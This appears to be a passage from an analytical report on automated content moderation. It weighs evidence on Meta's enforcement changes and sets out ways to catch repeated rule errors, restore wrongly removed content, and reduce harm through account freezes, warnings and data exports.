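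The change in harmful content is harder to determine. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, but Meta changed how its reviewers label the samples in 2025, and said in March 2026 that it would use AI tools to measure prevalence in its next reports. Meta attributes the latest rise, from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, to real-world events. Over the same six months, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Better detection can therefore offset some of the harm from more cautious removal.

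Averages can also hide harm to a small group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a threefold increase in abuse overall. Comments aimed at 100 politicians are too small a share of Facebook's content to change the prevalence of abuse across the platform much.

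The study had no comparison group, though, and a new administration took office in the same month as Meta's announcement, so political anger may explain some of the increase. Calls for murder are also among the serious violations that Meta said its filters would still look for. If enforcement against threats did weaken, the higher confidence requirement is a more likely cause than the decision to wait for reports of lesser violations.

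### Catching faults that repeat

Higher thresholds don't help when one bad rule or list entry causes the same mistake thousands of times. A platform can catch some of these mistakes by running a new rule on old posts and recording which ones it would remove. If reviewers check a random 300 of those and find no mistakes, the platform can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the removals would be wrong. At a minute per post, the check takes five hours of reviewer time.

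Testing a rule on old posts can't show how it will treat footage from a new war. It also wouldn't have caught Discord's bug, which kept people banned after staff had cleared them. Discord could have found that bug by putting test accounts through the whole process, including the review and the lifting of the ban. According to Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how they test their automated systems.

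Once a rule is in use, an alarm can alert staff when removals or reversals on appeal suddenly increase. A jump in removals may only mean that spammers have launched an attack, so a jump in reversals is better evidence of a fault. The jump in reversals can also appear early. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a platform with a million removals and an error limit of 3% would reach its limit at 30,000 reversals, which is only 20% of the total if 150,000 removals are eventually reversed.

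Alarms need to cover individual rules and list entries, because a fault in one may barely affect the platform's totals. But adding alarms also produces more false ones. If each of 100 independent alarms has a 2.5% chance of going off by accident, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. Staff who see false alarms every day may start to ignore them.

An alarm also needs someone to respond to it. Meta's alarm about the Colombian police cartoon worked, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. The company's later "circuit breaker" is a better design because it stops enforcement before requesting a review. Recent staff cuts make this more important. According to Dupré, one Meta employee described repeatedly trying to contact teams about a problem before learning that the company had disbanded them.

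Checking the stored lists directly can find mistakes that alarms based on appeals can't, namely those that nobody contests and those that appeal reviewers would make too. The terrorism list shared through GIFCT covers about 408,000 distinct items. Looking at each for one minute would take 6,800 hours, or about a year's work for four reviewers, and videos would take longer. A platform could start with the entries that match the most posts, since a mistake there does the most damage. Because GIFCT stores only hashes, each company would have to check the originals of the entries it added.

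Meta said in December 2025 that it regularly audits the accounts it has banned under its rules on dangerous organisations. It also said it would keep reviewing banned accounts more widely, partly to check that it was not still enforcing policies it had abolished. This is useful alongside checks for mistakes, because a ban that was correct when Meta imposed it can have no basis a year later.

When an appeal exposes a fault that also affected other people, the platform should restore their content and accounts too, even if they never appealed. This requires a record of which rule, model version and list entry caused each removal. YouTube can release every claim based on a bad reference file because it records which file each claim came from.

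If the fault is a harmless image on a banned list, the platform can simply restore everything. The decision is harder if a faulty classifier removed 10,000 posts and a sample shows that 70% of them broke the rules. Restoring them all would return 3,000 innocent posts and 7,000 violations. With the spam values used earlier (*a* = 4, *b* = 1), this prevents 12,000 units of harm and causes 7,000, so it is worth doing. Rescoring the posts with a repaired model would be better still. In either case, the platform also has to cancel the strikes and bans that resulted from the wrongful removals.

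### Making mistakes less harmful

A platform can also reduce *a*, the harm that each mistake does. Instead of closing a suspicious account, it can stop the account from posting until someone reviews it, much as Discord meant to do with uploads. Suppose a one-day freeze does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and stops a guilty one from causing any. For the account that scored 0.8, a freeze followed by an accurate review has an expected harm of 0.7, compared with 6 for automatic closure.

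Freezing an account does little to reduce the harm of a wrongful ban if the review takes months, because a long freeze harms a shop about as much as a ban does. A platform can also justify short freezes at lower scores because they do less harm, so more innocent people will have their accounts frozen.

The read-only mode that the Oversight Board suggested for Instagram would work similarly. The Board argued that stopping people from posting would influence their behaviour more than blocking live broadcasts. That is plausible, but the Board cited no trial. Meta already uses temporary suspensions for public leaders during civil unrest.

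For posts, a platform can hide or filter offensive material without deleting it. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 200,000 users. Filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved, so it can protect readers but is unlikely to improve anyone's conduct.

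Warning users before acting gives them a chance to supply missing context. The Board suggests that people who appeal should be able to choose labels such as "it's satire", and a platform could offer the same labels before it removes anything. Let *s* be the share of innocent users whose explanation would prevent the mistake, and *d* the share of a violation's harm that happens during the notice period. A warning is worthwhile when

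*s*(1 − *p*)*a* > *dpb*.

If we use the spam values and a score of 0.9, and assume that half of innocent users explain themselves successfully, *d* has to be below 22%. A week's notice would be far too long for a new post whose daily views halve each day, because the post gets 99% of its views in the first week. But leaving the little-seen Colombian cartoon up for another week would have done almost no harm, even if it had broken the rules.

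Banned users should also be able to download their photographs, messages and contacts. An export can't replace followers or income, but it would have preserved much of what Jasmine Ault lost. The platform would have to leave out files it suspects are illegal and check the person's identity carefully to keep the data from thieves. The Board also wants banned users to still be able to see the reasons for the decision and use the appeal process.

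### Do delays and warnings help spammers?

Spammers and scammers can use a notice period to reach more victims, delete evidence or work out what triggered the filter. They are also far too numerous to review individually. Meta took action against about a billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025, according to eMarketer. Checking them at one minute each would have required about 37,000 full-time reviewers.

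The objection is convincing for new accounts that behave like thousands of others. An innocent person who loses a day-old account loses very little, so *a* is small and software can reasonably act alone. Warnings are also unsuitable for threats, intimate images and live violence, which do much of their harm within hours.

The case for closing an account immediately, without notice or review, is much weaker when the account has years of history. Freezing the account stops a scam as quickly as closing it does, and the platform can then give the owner notice and a review before any permanent closure. A platform can likewise remove a threatening post immediately and take longer to decide about the account.

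Temporary penalties can leave a determined abuser free to continue. The man who threatened a journalist on Instagram kept breaking the rules despite ten restrictions, though these blocked only live broadcasts and a suspension might have worked better. After the ban, he continued on other platforms with a much smaller audience, whereas a 30-day suspension would have let him return to more than 70,000 followers.

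Treating older accounts more leniently also makes them more attractive to steal. If a hacked account starts posting scams, a warning sent through the account may reach only the thief. Freezing the account stops the scam and preserves it for its owner, provided the platform can contact the owner some other way.
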